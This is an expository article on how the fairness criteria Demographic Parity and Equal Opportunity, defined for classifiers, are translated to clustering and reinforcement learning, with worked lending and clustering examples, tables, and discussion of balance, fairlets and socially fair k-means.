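# Demographic Parity and Equal Opportunity in clustering and reinforcement learning

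## The two definitions as written for classifiers

Group fairness is a family of criteria for judging automated decisions about people. Each one compares the results of a protected group, meaning people who share an attribute such as race or sex, with everyone else's. Researchers wrote many of these criteria for classifiers, which are programs that make a single prediction about each person, such as whether a loan applicant will repay. Demographic Parity and Equal Opportunity are two such criteria. In *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, a study of how to train fairer classifiers, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe them as the most popular group fairness criteria.

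Much of machine learning doesn't involve the kind of prediction a classifier makes. Clustering programs group people by similarity, and reinforcement learning programs choose one action after another. The classifier definitions take for granted what counts as a positive outcome and who counts as qualified. Applying Demographic Parity in these other settings requires first deciding what a positive outcome is, and applying Equal Opportunity also requires deciding who is qualified. Researchers have made these decisions differently, sometimes for the same case.

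### The definitions, computed on a table of loans

Each person in the population has features X, such as income or payment history, a group Z, which is 0 or 1, and a true label Y. For a loan, Y=1 means the person would repay and Y=0 means they would default. The classifier takes X, and perhaps Z, and returns a prediction Ŷ, which is also 0 or 1. The lender approves the loan when Ŷ=1. The designer normally chooses a classifier that minimizes either the number of wrong predictions or the loss they cause.

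Demographic Parity holds when each group receives the positive outcome at the same rate:

P(Ŷ=1 | Z=0) = P(Ŷ=1 | Z=1)

Equal Opportunity holds when qualified members of each group receive it at the same rate. For a classifier, "qualified" means Y=1, so this is Demographic Parity restricted to the people who would repay:

P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, Z=0) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, Z=1)

Exact equality is rare in real data, so Liu and colleagues report the absolute difference between the two sides of each equation. A smaller difference means a fairer classifier.

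Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each group. Under Rule A in the table, the lender has long records on group Z=1 and screens those applicants well, but it has almost no records on group Z=0, so it approves half of that group at random. Under Rule B, the lender has gathered better data on group Z=0 and screens both groups carefully.

| | Group Z=0 | Group Z=1 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay (Y=1) | 40 | 60 |
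| Would default (Y=0) | 60 | 40 |
| Rule A: approvals among those who would repay | 20 | 48 |
| Rule A: approvals among those who would default | 30 | 2 |
| Rule B: approvals among those who would repay | 32 | 48 |
| Rule B: approvals among those who would default | 3 | 2 |

Under Rule A, the lender approves 50 of 100 applicants in each group, so Demographic Parity holds exactly. But it approves 20 of the 40 good applicants in group Z=0 (50%) and 48 of the 60 in group Z=1 (80%), so Equal Opportunity fails with a gap of 0.3. Under Rule B, the lender approves 80% of good applicants in both groups, which satisfies Equal Opportunity. Demographic Parity fails because the overall approval rates are 35% in group Z=0 and 50% in group Z=1.

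A classifier can satisfy both criteria at once. If the lender approved 32 good applicants and 18 bad ones in group Z=0, and kept its decisions for group Z=1, it would approve 50% of all applicants and 80% of good applicants in each group. It would also make 15 more bad loans than under Rule B. When repayment rates differ between groups, a perfectly accurate classifier cannot satisfy Demographic Parity. In this example, it would approve 40% of one group and 60% of the other.

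### What each criterion is meant to secure

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, call Demographic Parity "statistical parity". Under it, they say, members of both groups are equally likely to receive any given outcome, and a person's outcome gives no clue to their group. Deleting Z from the data does little to prevent discrimination, because other features often encode Z (an address may reveal race, for instance) and a classifier can discriminate through them. Parity depends only on the outcomes, so it detects this discrimination whichever features the classifier uses.

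Dwork and colleagues nevertheless reject parity as a sufficient account of fairness, and give three examples in which the problem is who gets chosen within a group. In the first, the most talented students of the protected group go into science and engineering, while the most talented of everyone else go into finance. An organisation that recruits economists at equal rates from both will pick the wrong people from the protected group, without any ill will. In the second, a firm deliberately picks unqualified members of the group to build a case against hiring more of them. Rule A would produce a similar record. Of the 50 loans to group Z=0, 30 end in default, compared with 2 of the 50 loans to group Z=1, and a lender could cite those figures to justify turning the group away next year, though its own screening is at fault. In the third, an advertiser shows a product equally often to both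 groups, but picks likely buyers from the protected group and very unlikely ones from outside it. The showings satisfy parity, but the clicks still reveal who belongs to the group.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed Equal Opportunity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* in response to problems like these. They object that parity lets a lender accept qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, and that it rules out the perfect classifier. Equal Opportunity requires that people who will repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. It sets no requirement for people who will default, and a perfect classifier always satisfies it.

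They also value the incentive that equal opportunity creates. Without better data, the lender with no useful records on group Z=0 would have to approve 80% of all applicants there to approve 80% of the good ones. That means 80 loans, 48 of them bad. With better data, it reaches the same 80% with 3 bad loans. The lender therefore bears the losses from its poor data, which gives the party able to improve the data a reason to do so.

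Hardt and colleagues measured what the criteria cost a lender, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and assuming that the lender breaks even on applicants with an 82% chance of not defaulting. With a separate cut-off for each of four racial groups, the lender made 92.8% of its maximum unconstrained profit under Equal Opportunity and 69.8% under Demographic Parity. A single race-blind cut-off yielded 99.3%, but black applicants who would not have defaulted were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. Demographic Parity reversed that disadvantage. These percentages depend on the dataset and the break-even point, so they are a poor guide to what Demographic Parity would cost elsewhere.

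Equal Opportunity, unlike parity, requires a label Y, and Hardt and colleagues warn that the measurement of this label may be unreliable or biased. If a company uses prejudiced appraisals to decide who its "good" employees are, equal hiring rates among people with that label preserve the prejudice. Even a trustworthy label is not enough to establish fairness. Hardt and colleagues construct two situations with identical statistics for label, group and score. In one, the most accurate score uses group membership directly, and in the other it uses only a feature such as wealth, which itself determines the chance of repayment. Most people would judge the two differently, but no test that uses only Y, Z and the score can distinguish them. Hardt and colleagues therefore offer their criterion as a way to find problems that need a closer look, and don't treat passing it as proof of fairness.

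### Clustering and Markov decision processes

A clustering program receives a set of points, with a distance between every two of them, and divides the set into k clusters. Each point may stand for a person, and nearby points for similar people. *Fair Clustering Through Fairlets* (Chierichetti, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) uses two standard objectives, both of which give each cluster one of its own points as a centre. The k-center objective minimizes the greatest distance from any point to its centre, and the k-median objective minimizes the sum of these distances. Take points on a line at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 15, with k=2. The best clusters under both objectives are {0, 1, 2} with its centre at 1 and {10, 11, 15} with its centre at 11. The greatest distance is 4, from 11 to 15, and the sum is 1+0+1+1+0+4 = 7. Ordinarily each point joins its nearest centre, so the list of centres determines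 the clustering. If every cluster must contain both groups in similar numbers (the requirement of "balance"), some points may have to join a centre further away, and the program then also needs an assignment function that gives the cluster of each point.

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of repeated decisions. At each step the world is in some state, the decision-maker takes an action and receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually discounted. With a discount factor of 0.9, three successive rewards of 10 give a return of 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with a high expected return, typically by trial and error, when the decision-maker does not know the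 probabilities or rewards in advance. *Fairness with Dynamics* (Wen, Bastani and Topcu, 2019) models lending as an MDP. The state is the lender's running estimate of an applicant's chance of repaying, kept as two counts. After a loan, the favourable count rises by one if the applicant repays, and the unfavourable count rises by one otherwise. The unfavourable count can also rise after a refusal, because the applicant may turn to more expensive credit and end up poorer. The reward is the lender's expected profit minus a penalty for risk.

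### Four assumptions that hold for classifiers

Neither a cluster nor a policy has an obvious Ŷ or Y. In *Generalizing Group Fairness in Machine Learning via Utilities*, Blandin and Kash (2023) trace this difficulty to four assumptions, usually implicit, in the classifier definitions. Some of these assumptions can fail for classifiers too.

Demographic Parity assumes that a positive prediction is good for the person who receives it. But a loan approval helps an applicant who goes on to repay and harms one who goes on to default. Rule A satisfies Demographic Parity because it approves 50 applicants in each group, even though 30 of those approved in group Z=0 will default.

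Equal Opportunity adds the assumption that the true label does not depend on the decision. The numbers 40 and 60 in the first row of the table are assumed to be facts about the applicants that no lending rule can change. Blandin and Kash give a counterexample in which some convicted people will reoffend only if a judge sends them to prison, so the judge's decision determines who looks qualified.

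Both definitions also assume that the task is to predict a hidden label once for each person. A reinforcement learning program is designed to achieve a high return, and it may make many decisions about the same person, in which case fairness may need to apply to the whole sequence.

Finally, the decision about one person must not affect the decision about another. A classifier can score applicants one at a time and in any order. Drawing electoral districts, by contrast, is a clustering problem with voters as the points. How well a district represents a voter depends on who else lives in it, so nobody can judge one voter's assignment without looking at the others.

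| Assumption | In clustering | In reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| A positive prediction is good for the person | Fails: no cluster is the positive one | Often fails: an action's worth depends on the state and on what follows |
| The true label does not depend on the decision | Does not arise: there is no label | Often fails: actions change people's later states |
| The task is to predict a hidden label | Fails: the task is to keep distances small | Fails: the task is to maximise return |
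| One person's decision does not affect another's | Fails: a cluster is made up of other people | Fails when people compete for the same places |

The top left cell needs a caveat, because cluster membership is not itself a benefit and may be worth a great deal or nothing. Chierichetti and colleagues note that engineers often use clustering only to add a column to a dataset recording each person's cluster, and any good or harm comes from the later program that uses that column. *Fair Clustering* (Dickerson, Esmaeili and colleagues, 2024), a critique of the field, argues that the literature lacks a clear account of utility and has trouble accounting for these downstream effects. It gives examples in which a fair clustering algorithm does significant damage to social welfare.

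For reinforcement learning, the most damaging failure concerns the label. In *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints*, Deng, Sun and colleagues (2022) give each person a hidden qualification status that can change after every decision. They mention borrowers who close credit cards to alter their credit scores in response to a bank's policy. Each person still has a label in this model, but there is a different one at each step, and it depends partly on the decision-maker's earlier choices. Whether decisions about one person affect those about others depends on the problem. They don't if each episode concerns one borrower and the bank has enough money for all. They can in hiring, an example from an earlier version of Blandin and Kash's *Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities* (2021), because hiring one candidate may rule out hiring another later.

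Equal Opportunity is harder to extend to new settings than Demographic Parity. Restating Demographic Parity requires a substitute for the positive outcome. Equal Opportunity also requires a substitute for the true label Y, and clustering has no labels on which to base one.

### The constant classifier

Classifiers can also satisfy both criteria on any population, however unequal. (Equal Opportunity needs at least one qualified person in each group, or else a rate is undefined.) A lender who approves everybody satisfies both, since every rate in both equations is 1. So does a lender who refuses everybody, since every rate is 0, and so does one who decides each case by tossing the same coin. Hardt and colleagues mention the constant classifier only as a trivial solution, and it is useless as a lending policy. But because such a solution always exists, the only question is how much accuracy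 or profit the decision-maker gives up to satisfy the criteria.

The argument works because the same prediction counts as the same outcome for everyone. When it doesn't, identical treatment can leave the groups unequal, and a fair solution may not exist. In clustering, Chierichetti and colleagues observe that no clustering can be better balanced than the dataset as a whole, so if one group is larger, the groups can't have equal numbers in every cluster. In reinforcement learning, Wen and colleagues prove that some MDPs have no policy that satisfies their version of Demographic Parity. They can guarantee a fair policy when the benefit to the individual depends only on the action, for example when a loan offer counts the same for every applicant. Their proof uses a policy that ignores the state, just as the constant classifier and the coin ignore their input.

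## Demographic Parity in clustering as equal shares in every cluster

A classifier gives each person a prediction Ŷ, and a clustering program gives each person a cluster number J. The most common translation of Demographic Parity puts J where Ŷ stood. Because J can take more than two values, the equation has to hold for each of them:

P(J=k | Z=0) = P(J=k | Z=1) for every cluster k

If a third of group Z=0 is in cluster 1, then a third of group Z=1 must be there too, and the two groups' shares must also match in every other cluster. Here k stands for any one cluster, not the number of clusters as in "k-center". The probabilities are fractions of the people in the dataset.

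### Equal shares and equal proportions

*Fair Model-Based Clustering* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) states the requirement in roughly this form. *Accelerating Spectral Clustering under Fairness Constraints* (Tonin, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) starts from the clusters instead, defining a clustering as fair if each group makes up the same proportion of every cluster as of the whole dataset. The two conditions are equivalent.

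Suppose the equation above holds. The fraction of all people in cluster k is a weighted average of the two groups' fractions, and these are equal, so both of them equal P(J=k). Bayes' rule then gives

P(Z=1 | J=k) = P(J=k | Z=1) × P(Z=1) / P(J=k) = P(Z=1)

which means that group Z=1 has the same share of cluster k as of the dataset. The argument also runs backwards. If P(Z=1 | J=k) = P(Z=1), Bayes' rule gives P(J=k | Z=1) = P(J=k). Group Z=0 fills the rest of the cluster, so its proportion is right too, and P(J=k | Z=0) = P(J=k). In statistical terms J is independent of Z, and a person's cluster gives no clue to their group.

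Six points lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 15. Points 0, 1 and 15 belong to group Z=0 and the other three to group Z=1. The optimal two clusters under both k-median and k-center are {0, 1, 2} and {10, 11, 15}. They fail the condition because the first contains two thirds of group Z=0 and one third of group Z=1. Each cluster needs equal numbers from both groups to pass. The optimal clusters that meet this requirement are {0, 1, 2, 10} and {11, 15}, which separate point 10 from its neighbour at 11. The k-median cost rises from 7 to 15 and the k-center cost from 4 to 8.

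Sometimes no division of the data meets this requirement. In *On the cost of essentially fair clusterings*, Bercea, Groß and colleagues (2018) give the example of 49 red and 51 blue points, which can't be split into smaller sets with exactly that ratio. Park and colleagues avoid the problem by giving each person a probability of belonging to each cluster. A fair solution then always exists, because the program could use the same probabilities for everyone.

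### Balance and the 80% rule

Chierichetti and colleagues, who introduced fair clustering, allow some departure from exact proportions and measure it by balance. The balance of a cluster is the smaller of two ratios, Z=0 members to Z=1 members and the reverse. It is 1 when the groups have equal numbers and 0 when one group is missing. The balance of a clustering is the lowest balance among its clusters. Their (t,k)-fair problem is to find the division into k clusters that minimizes the clustering objective while keeping the balance of every cluster at or above t. Setting t=0 gives ordinary clustering, and t can't exceed the balance of the dataset.

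The table shows 200 people in two clusters.

| | Cluster A | Cluster B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members from group Z=0 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Members from group Z=1 | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Balance | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Fraction of group Z=0 in the cluster | 50% | 50% | |
| Fraction of group Z=1 in the cluster | 33% | 67% | |

With two groups, a clustering that is as well balanced as the dataset satisfies Demographic Parity. Here, 60% of the dataset belongs to group Z=1, so its balance is 0.67. A cluster with at least that balance draws between 40% and 60% of its members from Z=1. The average of these shares, weighted by cluster size, must be 60%, so every cluster's share must be exactly 60%. If the required balance t is lower than the dataset's, a clustering can meet it without satisfying parity. Cluster A, for example, has a perfect balance of 1 but contains half of group Z=0 and only a third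 of group Z=1.

Chierichetti and colleagues justify balance by citing disparate impact, a doctrine of US discrimination law that dates from the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). In their summary, decision-makers should not use protected attributes explicitly, and their decisions should not differ disproportionately between protected classes. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 80% rule treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign of disparate impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's. The p%-rule generalises this to any percentage, and Chierichetti and colleagues describe their notion of fairness as closely related to it.

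Balance matches the 80% rule more loosely than this suggests. The 80% rule compares selection rates, while balance compares head counts inside a cluster, and the two ratios are equal only when the groups are the same size. People from group Z=1 enter cluster A at 67% of the rate of group Z=0, which would fail the 80% rule despite the perfect balance. The rule also concerns something people want, such as a job, and being in cluster A has no consequences yet. Balance is also in tension with the first half of the doctrine, because Chierichetti and colleagues show that a program blind to Z can produce very unfair clusters, and they conclude that it must use Z explicitly. *Fair Algorithms for Clustering* (Bera, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2019) points out that disparate impact is illegal only if the decision-maker cannot justify it.

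### Fairlets

To compute balanced clusterings, Chierichetti and colleagues first divide the dataset into fairlets, very small sets that each meet the target balance t. They then pick one point to represent each fairlet, run an ordinary clustering algorithm on the representatives, and assign every fairlet to its representative's cluster. The final clusters meet the target because each is a union of fairlets, and if two sets each have at least t members of either group for every member of the other, so does their union.

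When the groups are equal in size and the target is 1, a fairlet is a pair with one member from each group. For k-center, the program finds the pairing that minimizes the largest distance within a pair. It runs a binary search over the distances in the dataset to find the smallest one that works, each time discarding pairs that are farther apart and checking whether the remaining pairs can still match every point. For k-median, it minimizes the sum of the distances within pairs instead.

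For a target of 1/2 or 1/3, a fairlet has one member from one group and up to two or three, respectively, from the other. The program finds fairlets by solving a minimum-cost flow problem, in which it sends units through a network with the smallest total penalty possible without exceeding any link's capacity. The penalty for using a link between two people is higher if they are far apart, and the capacities limit how many partners a person can have. The flow with the smallest penalty splits into stars, each with one person at the centre and their partners around them, and these stars are the fairlets. Finding the best fairlets is NP-hard for targets of 1/3 and below, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time.

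For perfectly balanced k-center, Chierichetti and colleagues state that the method keeps the greatest distance between a person and their cluster's centre to at most three times the optimum. A person's distance from the centre is at most their distance from their fairlet's representative plus the representative's distance from the centre. They bound the first distance by the optimum and the second by twice the optimum, which is the standard guarantee for ordinary k-center.

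The first of these bounds is wrong, as the six points show. The best pairs are {0, 2}, {1, 10} and {11, 15}, and the longest has length 9. But in the best fair clustering, the largest distance from a point to its centre is only 8, because point 2 lies between 1 and 10 and can be the centre for both. Two members of a cluster can be twice as far from each other as either is from the centre, so the argument supports a factor of 4, not 3. Chierichetti and colleagues already give 4 as their factor for targets of 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The result also depends on which point represents each pair. The program finds the best fair clustering if point 1 represents {1, 10}, but if point 10 does, it merges the pair with {11, 15} and the largest distance to a centre is 9.

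Backurs, Indyk and colleagues (2019) point out in *Scalable Fair Clustering* that one-to-many fairlets don't suit every ratio. If the groups stand in a ratio of 9 to 10, the program can't divide everyone into pairs, and the next available target, 1/2, is far looser than necessary. It could discard some of the larger group at random, but that would lose data. They give an algorithm that works for any whole-number ratio. Its running time grows almost in proportion to the number of points, whereas the original method took at least quadratic time, so doubling the dataset multiplied the original's time by four or more.

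### The measured price of fairness

Chierichetti and colleagues tested their method on three public datasets with a target balance of 0.5. They used 1,000 records of diabetes patients, balanced by gender; 1,000 records of a Portuguese bank's marketing calls, balanced by marital status; and 600 records from the 1994 US census, balanced by gender. With ordinary algorithms, the balance fell to 0 as the number of clusters grew in four of the six combinations of dataset and objective. With 12 clusters, the k-median solution for the bank data had three clusters drawn entirely from one group. The fairlet method kept to the target, but its objective values were higher, and therefore worse. As the number of clusters rose, its objective value levelled off at that of the fairlets themselves, since members of a fairlet have to stay together however many clusters there are.

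The price of fairness, as Dickerson and colleagues define it, is the cost of the best fair clustering divided by the cost of the best unconstrained one. For the six points it is 15/7, or about 2.1, under k-median. On real data nobody can usually compute either optimum, so the measured price depends on the algorithm as well as on the constraint. Bera and colleagues compared k-median costs for 20 clusters and a target balance of 0.5:

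| Method | Bank | Census |
|---|---|---|
| Chierichetti and colleagues | 555,000 | 36.5 million |
| Backurs and colleagues | 603,000 | 24.1 million |
| Bera and colleagues | 243,000 | 4.24 million |

All three methods aimed at the same balance, but on the census data the oldest had more than eight times the clustering cost of the newest. The comparison is a little rough because Bera and colleagues drew their own samples of 1,000 and 600 records, took the other figures from Backurs and colleagues, and allowed clusters to miss the target by a few people. Even so, a large part of the early method's clustering cost came from using fairlets rather than from the fairness requirement.

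Their own method runs any ordinary clustering algorithm, keeps the centres, and reassigns people among them to make the clustering objective as low as the fairness limits allow. With up to 10 clusters, the k-means objective, which is the sum of squared distances to the centres, was at most 15% higher for the fair solutions than for the ordinary ones. On a dataset of Taiwanese credit card holders the increase was at most 6%, although the ordinary clusters were very unfair. The centres were already well placed, and only the assignments had to change. Bercea and colleagues developed a similar method, and note that it suits a city reassigning pupils to schools, because the schools can't move.

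### Limits on shares, several groups, and the gap

*Fair Correlation Clustering* (Ahmadian, Epasto and colleagues, 2020) describes how researchers loosened the requirement of a single ratio between two groups. The first version required each group to have its exact proportion in every cluster. A later one set only an upper limit, for example that no group may exceed half of a cluster. This prevents any group from dominating a cluster but allows a third group to be missing from it. Bera and colleagues then set both an upper limit, "restricted dominance", and a lower limit, "minority protection", which can differ from group to group.

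In their experiments, Bera and colleagues derive both limits from one number, δ. A group's share of each cluster must be at least its share of the dataset times 1−δ, and at most its share of the dataset divided by 1−δ. With δ=0.2, a group that makes up 40% of the dataset must make up between 32% and 50% of every cluster. This setting is weaker than the 80% rule, although Bera and colleagues say it corresponds to the common reading of that rule. By Bayes' rule, it ensures that a group's members are assigned to each cluster at no less than 80% of the rate for the whole population, whereas the legal rule compares one group with another. If the 40% group makes up 32% of a cluster, its members are assigned to that cluster at 0.8 times the overall rate and everyone else at 1.13 times, so the group's rate is 0.71 times everyone else's.

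People also belong to several groups at once. Bera and colleagues found that equalising the census clusters by sex alone left them very uneven by race, while equalising them by race happened to even them out by sex as well. In the bank data, equal shares by marital status left large differences between people with and without a record of default. Meeting both requirements together often worsened the clustering only slightly more than meeting one.

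Balance is still a standard measure. Park and colleagues call it the most commonly used one, and Mantuano, Kammermann and Baumann (2026) adopt it in *Fast and effective algorithms for fair clustering at scale*, where they cluster nearly 2.5 million records. For more than two groups, both this paper and Tonin and colleagues take the smallest ratio between any two groups in a cluster. With this extension, a clustering can match the dataset's balance in every cluster and still violate parity. Suppose one cluster has 50, 30 and 10 members from three groups and another has 50, 50 and 10. The totals are 100, 80 and 20, so the dataset has a balance of 0.2, and so does each cluster. But the first cluster contains half of the largest group, half of the smallest and only three eighths of the middle one. The ratio depends only on the largest and smallest groups in a cluster, so the size of a group in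 between can vary without changing it.

Requiring exact proportions for every group rules this out but makes the clustering harder to compute. *Generalizing Fair Clustering to Multiple Groups* (Chakraborty, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) studies how to make an existing clustering fair with as few changes as possible. A fast exact algorithm exists for two groups of equal size, but the paper proves that the problem is NP-hard for three or more groups, even when all the groups are the same size.

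Some recent work replaces ratios with differences. Park and colleagues define the gap as the largest value, over all clusters, of

|P(J=k | Z=0) − P(J=k | Z=1)|

This is the measure that researchers use for classifiers, applied to each cluster. In *Fair Bayesian Model-Based Clustering*, Lee, Kim and Kim (2025) add up the differences over all clusters and halve the total, which gives a number from 0 to 1. They also prove that, for two groups of equal size, this number is 0 exactly when each member of one group can be matched with a different member of the other group in the same cluster. So every perfectly fair clustering of such groups consists of fairlets, even if the program didn't use fairlets to produce it.

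A very small cluster can make the balance, a ratio, much worse while barely changing the gap, a difference. Suppose a dataset has 500 people from each group, and a clustering puts two people from group Z=0 in one cluster and everyone else in another. The balance is 0, the worst possible, but the gap is only 0.004. Park and colleagues cite a bound under which the balance can differ from the dataset's by no more than the sum of the differences. Here the balance differs by 1 and the sum is 0.008, so the bound can't hold as they state it. They prefer the gap because it is easier to optimize numerically, but the choice of measure also determines whether isolating a few people counts as a serious failure or a negligible one.

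### Whether a cluster is an outcome

Renumbering the clusters doesn't change any of these measures, because no cluster is the positive outcome. If 80% of one group and 20% of another are in cluster 2, nobody gains or loses anything until someone acts on the cluster assignments, and equal shares don't by themselves give anyone equal treatment.

The usual argument for requiring equal shares in every cluster is that someone will act on the clusters. Bercea and colleagues describe clusters as a basis for decisions about each member, and worry that protected groups may be missing from the "desirable" ones. Dickerson and colleagues give the example of a company that divides people into market segments and advertises better-paid jobs to only some of them. The programmer may not know, at the time of clustering, which segments will get those advertisements.

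For one kind of later decision, this reply is entirely right. Suppose the decision depends only on the cluster number, so that everyone in cluster k receives the positive outcome with the same probability g(k). Then the rate for group Z=0 is

P(Ŷ=1 | Z=0) = sum over k of g(k) × P(J=k | Z=0)

and the rate for group Z=1 is the same sum with Z=1 in place of Z=0. If the groups have equal shares of every cluster, the two sums are equal, whatever g is. Demographic Parity holds for the later decision, even if the programmer never learns what it was. Nothing weaker would do. If the shares differ in some cluster, a decision-maker who rewards that cluster alone produces unequal rates. Equal shares are therefore exactly the condition that protects against every later rule based on J alone.

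By the same reasoning, Lee and colleagues' measure is the largest difference in rates that any such rule could produce. In the table of 200 people it is 1/6, and a company that advertised only to cluster A would reach 50% of one group and 33% of the other. If the company already knows which clusters are desirable, however, requiring equal shares in all the others may be unnecessary, and definitions that label clusters as good or bad make use of this.

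The guarantee no longer holds once the decision-maker uses anything besides the cluster number. Suppose a bank has two clusters, each with 50 people from group Z=1 and 50 from group Z=0, and approves everyone above a certain income. If 40 of the 50 people from Z=1 in each cluster pass but only 10 of the 50 from Z=0 do, the approval rates are 80% and 20%, even though each cluster is evenly split. When engineers add the cluster number to a dataset as another column, the program that uses it normally receives the other columns too. Dickerson and colleagues cite a general result that a sequence of fair algorithms need not be fair as a whole.

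Fair clusters can cause harm in some later steps. Analysts often flag points far from their cluster's centre as anomalies, and Dickerson and colleagues warn that fair clustering can cause false alarms concentrated in one group. The six points provide an example of a false alarm. After ordinary clustering, the point furthest from its centre is 15, which lies apart from the rest. After fair clustering, it is 10, which has a neighbour at distance 1 and is far from its centre only because the program moved it to meet the balance requirement.

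In other cases the analyst wants to find differences between groups. Dickerson and colleagues criticise Chierichetti and colleagues and Backurs and colleagues for using the diabetes data. Illness can take different forms in different groups, and clusters with equal shares may hide those differences from a doctor. Equal shares also don't prevent people from acting in bad faith. Bercea and colleagues imagine an official who wants a school with mostly boys and meets the quota by assigning girls who are very unlikely to attend. They mention Equal Opportunity as a possible alternative when there are only two clusters and the data include true labels, since the problem is then close to classification.

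Finally, people may care about more than which cluster they are in. In a school or an electoral district, such as a Chicago ward, they are also affected by who the other members are and how far away the centre is. Dickerson and colleagues describe a city in which groups live in separate areas, so balancing the schools would require long journeys for most pupils and could leave both groups worse off. They also construct a case with two fair clusterings of about equal objective value, one of which imposes the long distances on the red group and the other on the blue. For the six points, if the centres stay at 1 and 11, making the shares equal leaves the total distance for group Z=0 at 5 but raises the total for group Z=1 from 2 to 10.

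## Clustering definitions based on how well each group is served

Balance depends only on who belongs to each cluster, not on how far they are from its centre. When the centres are polling stations, that distance matters a lot to voters. *Fair Clustering via Equitable Group Representations* (Abbasi, Bhaskara and Venkatasubramanian, 2020) distinguishes two uses of clustering. Sometimes it sorts people into categories with benefits or harms attached, such as loan packages, and then it makes sense to spread each group evenly across the categories. At other times it finds a representative for each person, and people are well served if their representative is close. Balance can do harm in the second case. For example, if every electoral district has the same mix of parties as the whole region, the majority party can win all of them.

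Suppose four red people live at 0 on a line, four blue people live at 10, and a planner must form two clusters. The planner can give each colour its own cluster or put two people of each colour in each cluster. The mixed clusters might have one centre at 0 and the other at 10, or both centres at 0.

| | Separate clusters, centres at 0 and 10 | Mixed clusters, centres at 0 and 10 | Mixed clusters, both centres at 0 |
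|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average distance, red | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Average distance, blue | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Total distance | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The two mixed clusterings have the same balance and the same k-median cost. A program that minimizes total distance subject to perfect balance could return either one, though in the second every blue person travels 10 and no red person travels.

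### Average distance as the outcome

Let D be a person's distance to the nearest centre. Abbasi and colleagues' counterpart of Demographic Parity compares the groups' average distances:

E[D | Z=0] = E[D | Z=1]

They have the planner choose the centres that make the larger of the two averages as small as possible. They don't impose the equation as a constraint, because a planner could satisfy it by serving everyone badly. In the mixed clusters with a centre at each end, for example, both groups travel 5 on average when both could travel 0. Minimising the larger average selects the separate clusters, which have the worst possible balance.

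Serving both groups equally well can add little to the total distance, as the six points from the previous section show. With the ordinary centres at 1 and 11, the total distance is 5 for group Z=0 (points 0, 1 and 15) and 2 for group Z=1 (points 2, 10 and 11). If centres can go anywhere on the line, moving the second one to 12 gives each group a total of 4. The overall total rises from 7 to 8, whereas equal shares in every cluster raised it to 15.

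Finding the best centres is computationally hard, so Abbasi and colleagues first solve an easier problem, a linear program that can open fractions of centres and divide a person among several. Its solution can be much better than any that uses whole centres. For example, with m groups of one person each, all 10 apart, and m−1 centres, the linear program opens (m−1)/m of a centre at each person's location, which brings every group's average distance down to 10/m. With whole centres, one group has no centre at its location, so its average distance is 10.

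Abbasi and colleagues get around this by allowing extra centres. For any ε between 0 and 1, they prove that a fast algorithm can turn the fractional solution into at most k/(1−ε) whole centres, with the largest group average at most 2/ε times the fractional one. Setting ε to 1/2 gives up to twice as many centres and up to four times the distance. The algorithm takes people in order of their distance in the fractional solution, shortest first, and opens a centre at each person's location unless there is already one within 2/ε times that person's fractional distance. The distance bound therefore holds for every person, and so for every group's average.

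Later work needs fewer extra centres. *Constant-Factor Approximation Algorithms for Socially Fair k-Clustering* (2022) requires one per group. *Approximation Algorithms for Socially Fair Clustering* (2021) requires none, but its error bound grows slowly with the number of groups.

Abbasi and colleagues also measured how balance affects distances, using the algorithm of Backurs and colleagues. The synthetic dataset has 250 people around one location and 50 around another.

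| Average distance to the centre | Ordinary k-median | Balanced k-median |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, majority | 0.514 | 0.430 |
| Synthetic, minority | 0.678 | 3.476 |
| Census, women | 34,492 | 34,019 |
| Census, men | 35,083 | 35,876 |
| Bank, married | 627 | 622 |
| Bank, single | 682 | 694 |

In all three datasets, the group that was already worse served ended up further from its centres, and the other group ended up closer. The synthetic result resembles the last column of the eight-person table, with the centres near the majority and far from the minority. In the census and bank data, where the groups overlap, the worse-off group's average distance rose by only about 2%. Some of the increase may be due to the algorithm, since later methods found balanced clusterings with much shorter distances.

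Average distance is also an incomplete measure of service because it ignores crowding. Abbasi and colleagues cite a finding that voters in predominantly black neighbourhoods waited 29% longer at the polls in 2016 than voters in white ones. Suppose two regions of the same shape are home to different groups, and one has 100 times as many people. Because the objective averages within groups, it favours two polling stations in each region, and those in the crowded region serve 100 times as many voters. Abbasi and colleagues therefore propose a version that limits the number of people per station.

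### Socially fair k-means

Ghadiri, Samadi and Vempala (2020), in *Socially Fair k-Means Clustering*, independently arrived at almost the same objective, but with squared distances. They modify Lloyd's algorithm, the usual method for k-means, which assigns everyone to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats. Their version, Fair-Lloyd, changes only the second step, moving the centres to minimise the larger of the two groups' average squared distances to their assigned centres.

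Within each cluster, the best centre lies on the line between the average position of the Z=0 members and that of the Z=1 members, since a centre off the line could move closer to both. As the centres move from the Z=0 averages towards the Z=1 averages, the cost rises for group Z=0 and falls for group Z=1. Fair-Lloyd searches for the point where the two costs are equal. If there is no such point, it puts the centres at the averages of the worse-off group. The two groups therefore usually end up with equal costs, although the objective does not require it.

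On census records of 48,842 people, ordinary k-means gave women an average k-means cost up to 15% higher than men's. The average cost for Asian and Pacific Islander people was up to four times that for white people. On 30,000 credit records, the average cost for less educated people was up to 12% higher than for more educated people. Fair-Lloyd made the average costs identical for women and men, and for the two education groups. The k-means cost for the whole population rose by at most 2.2% on the census data and 0.3% on the credit data.

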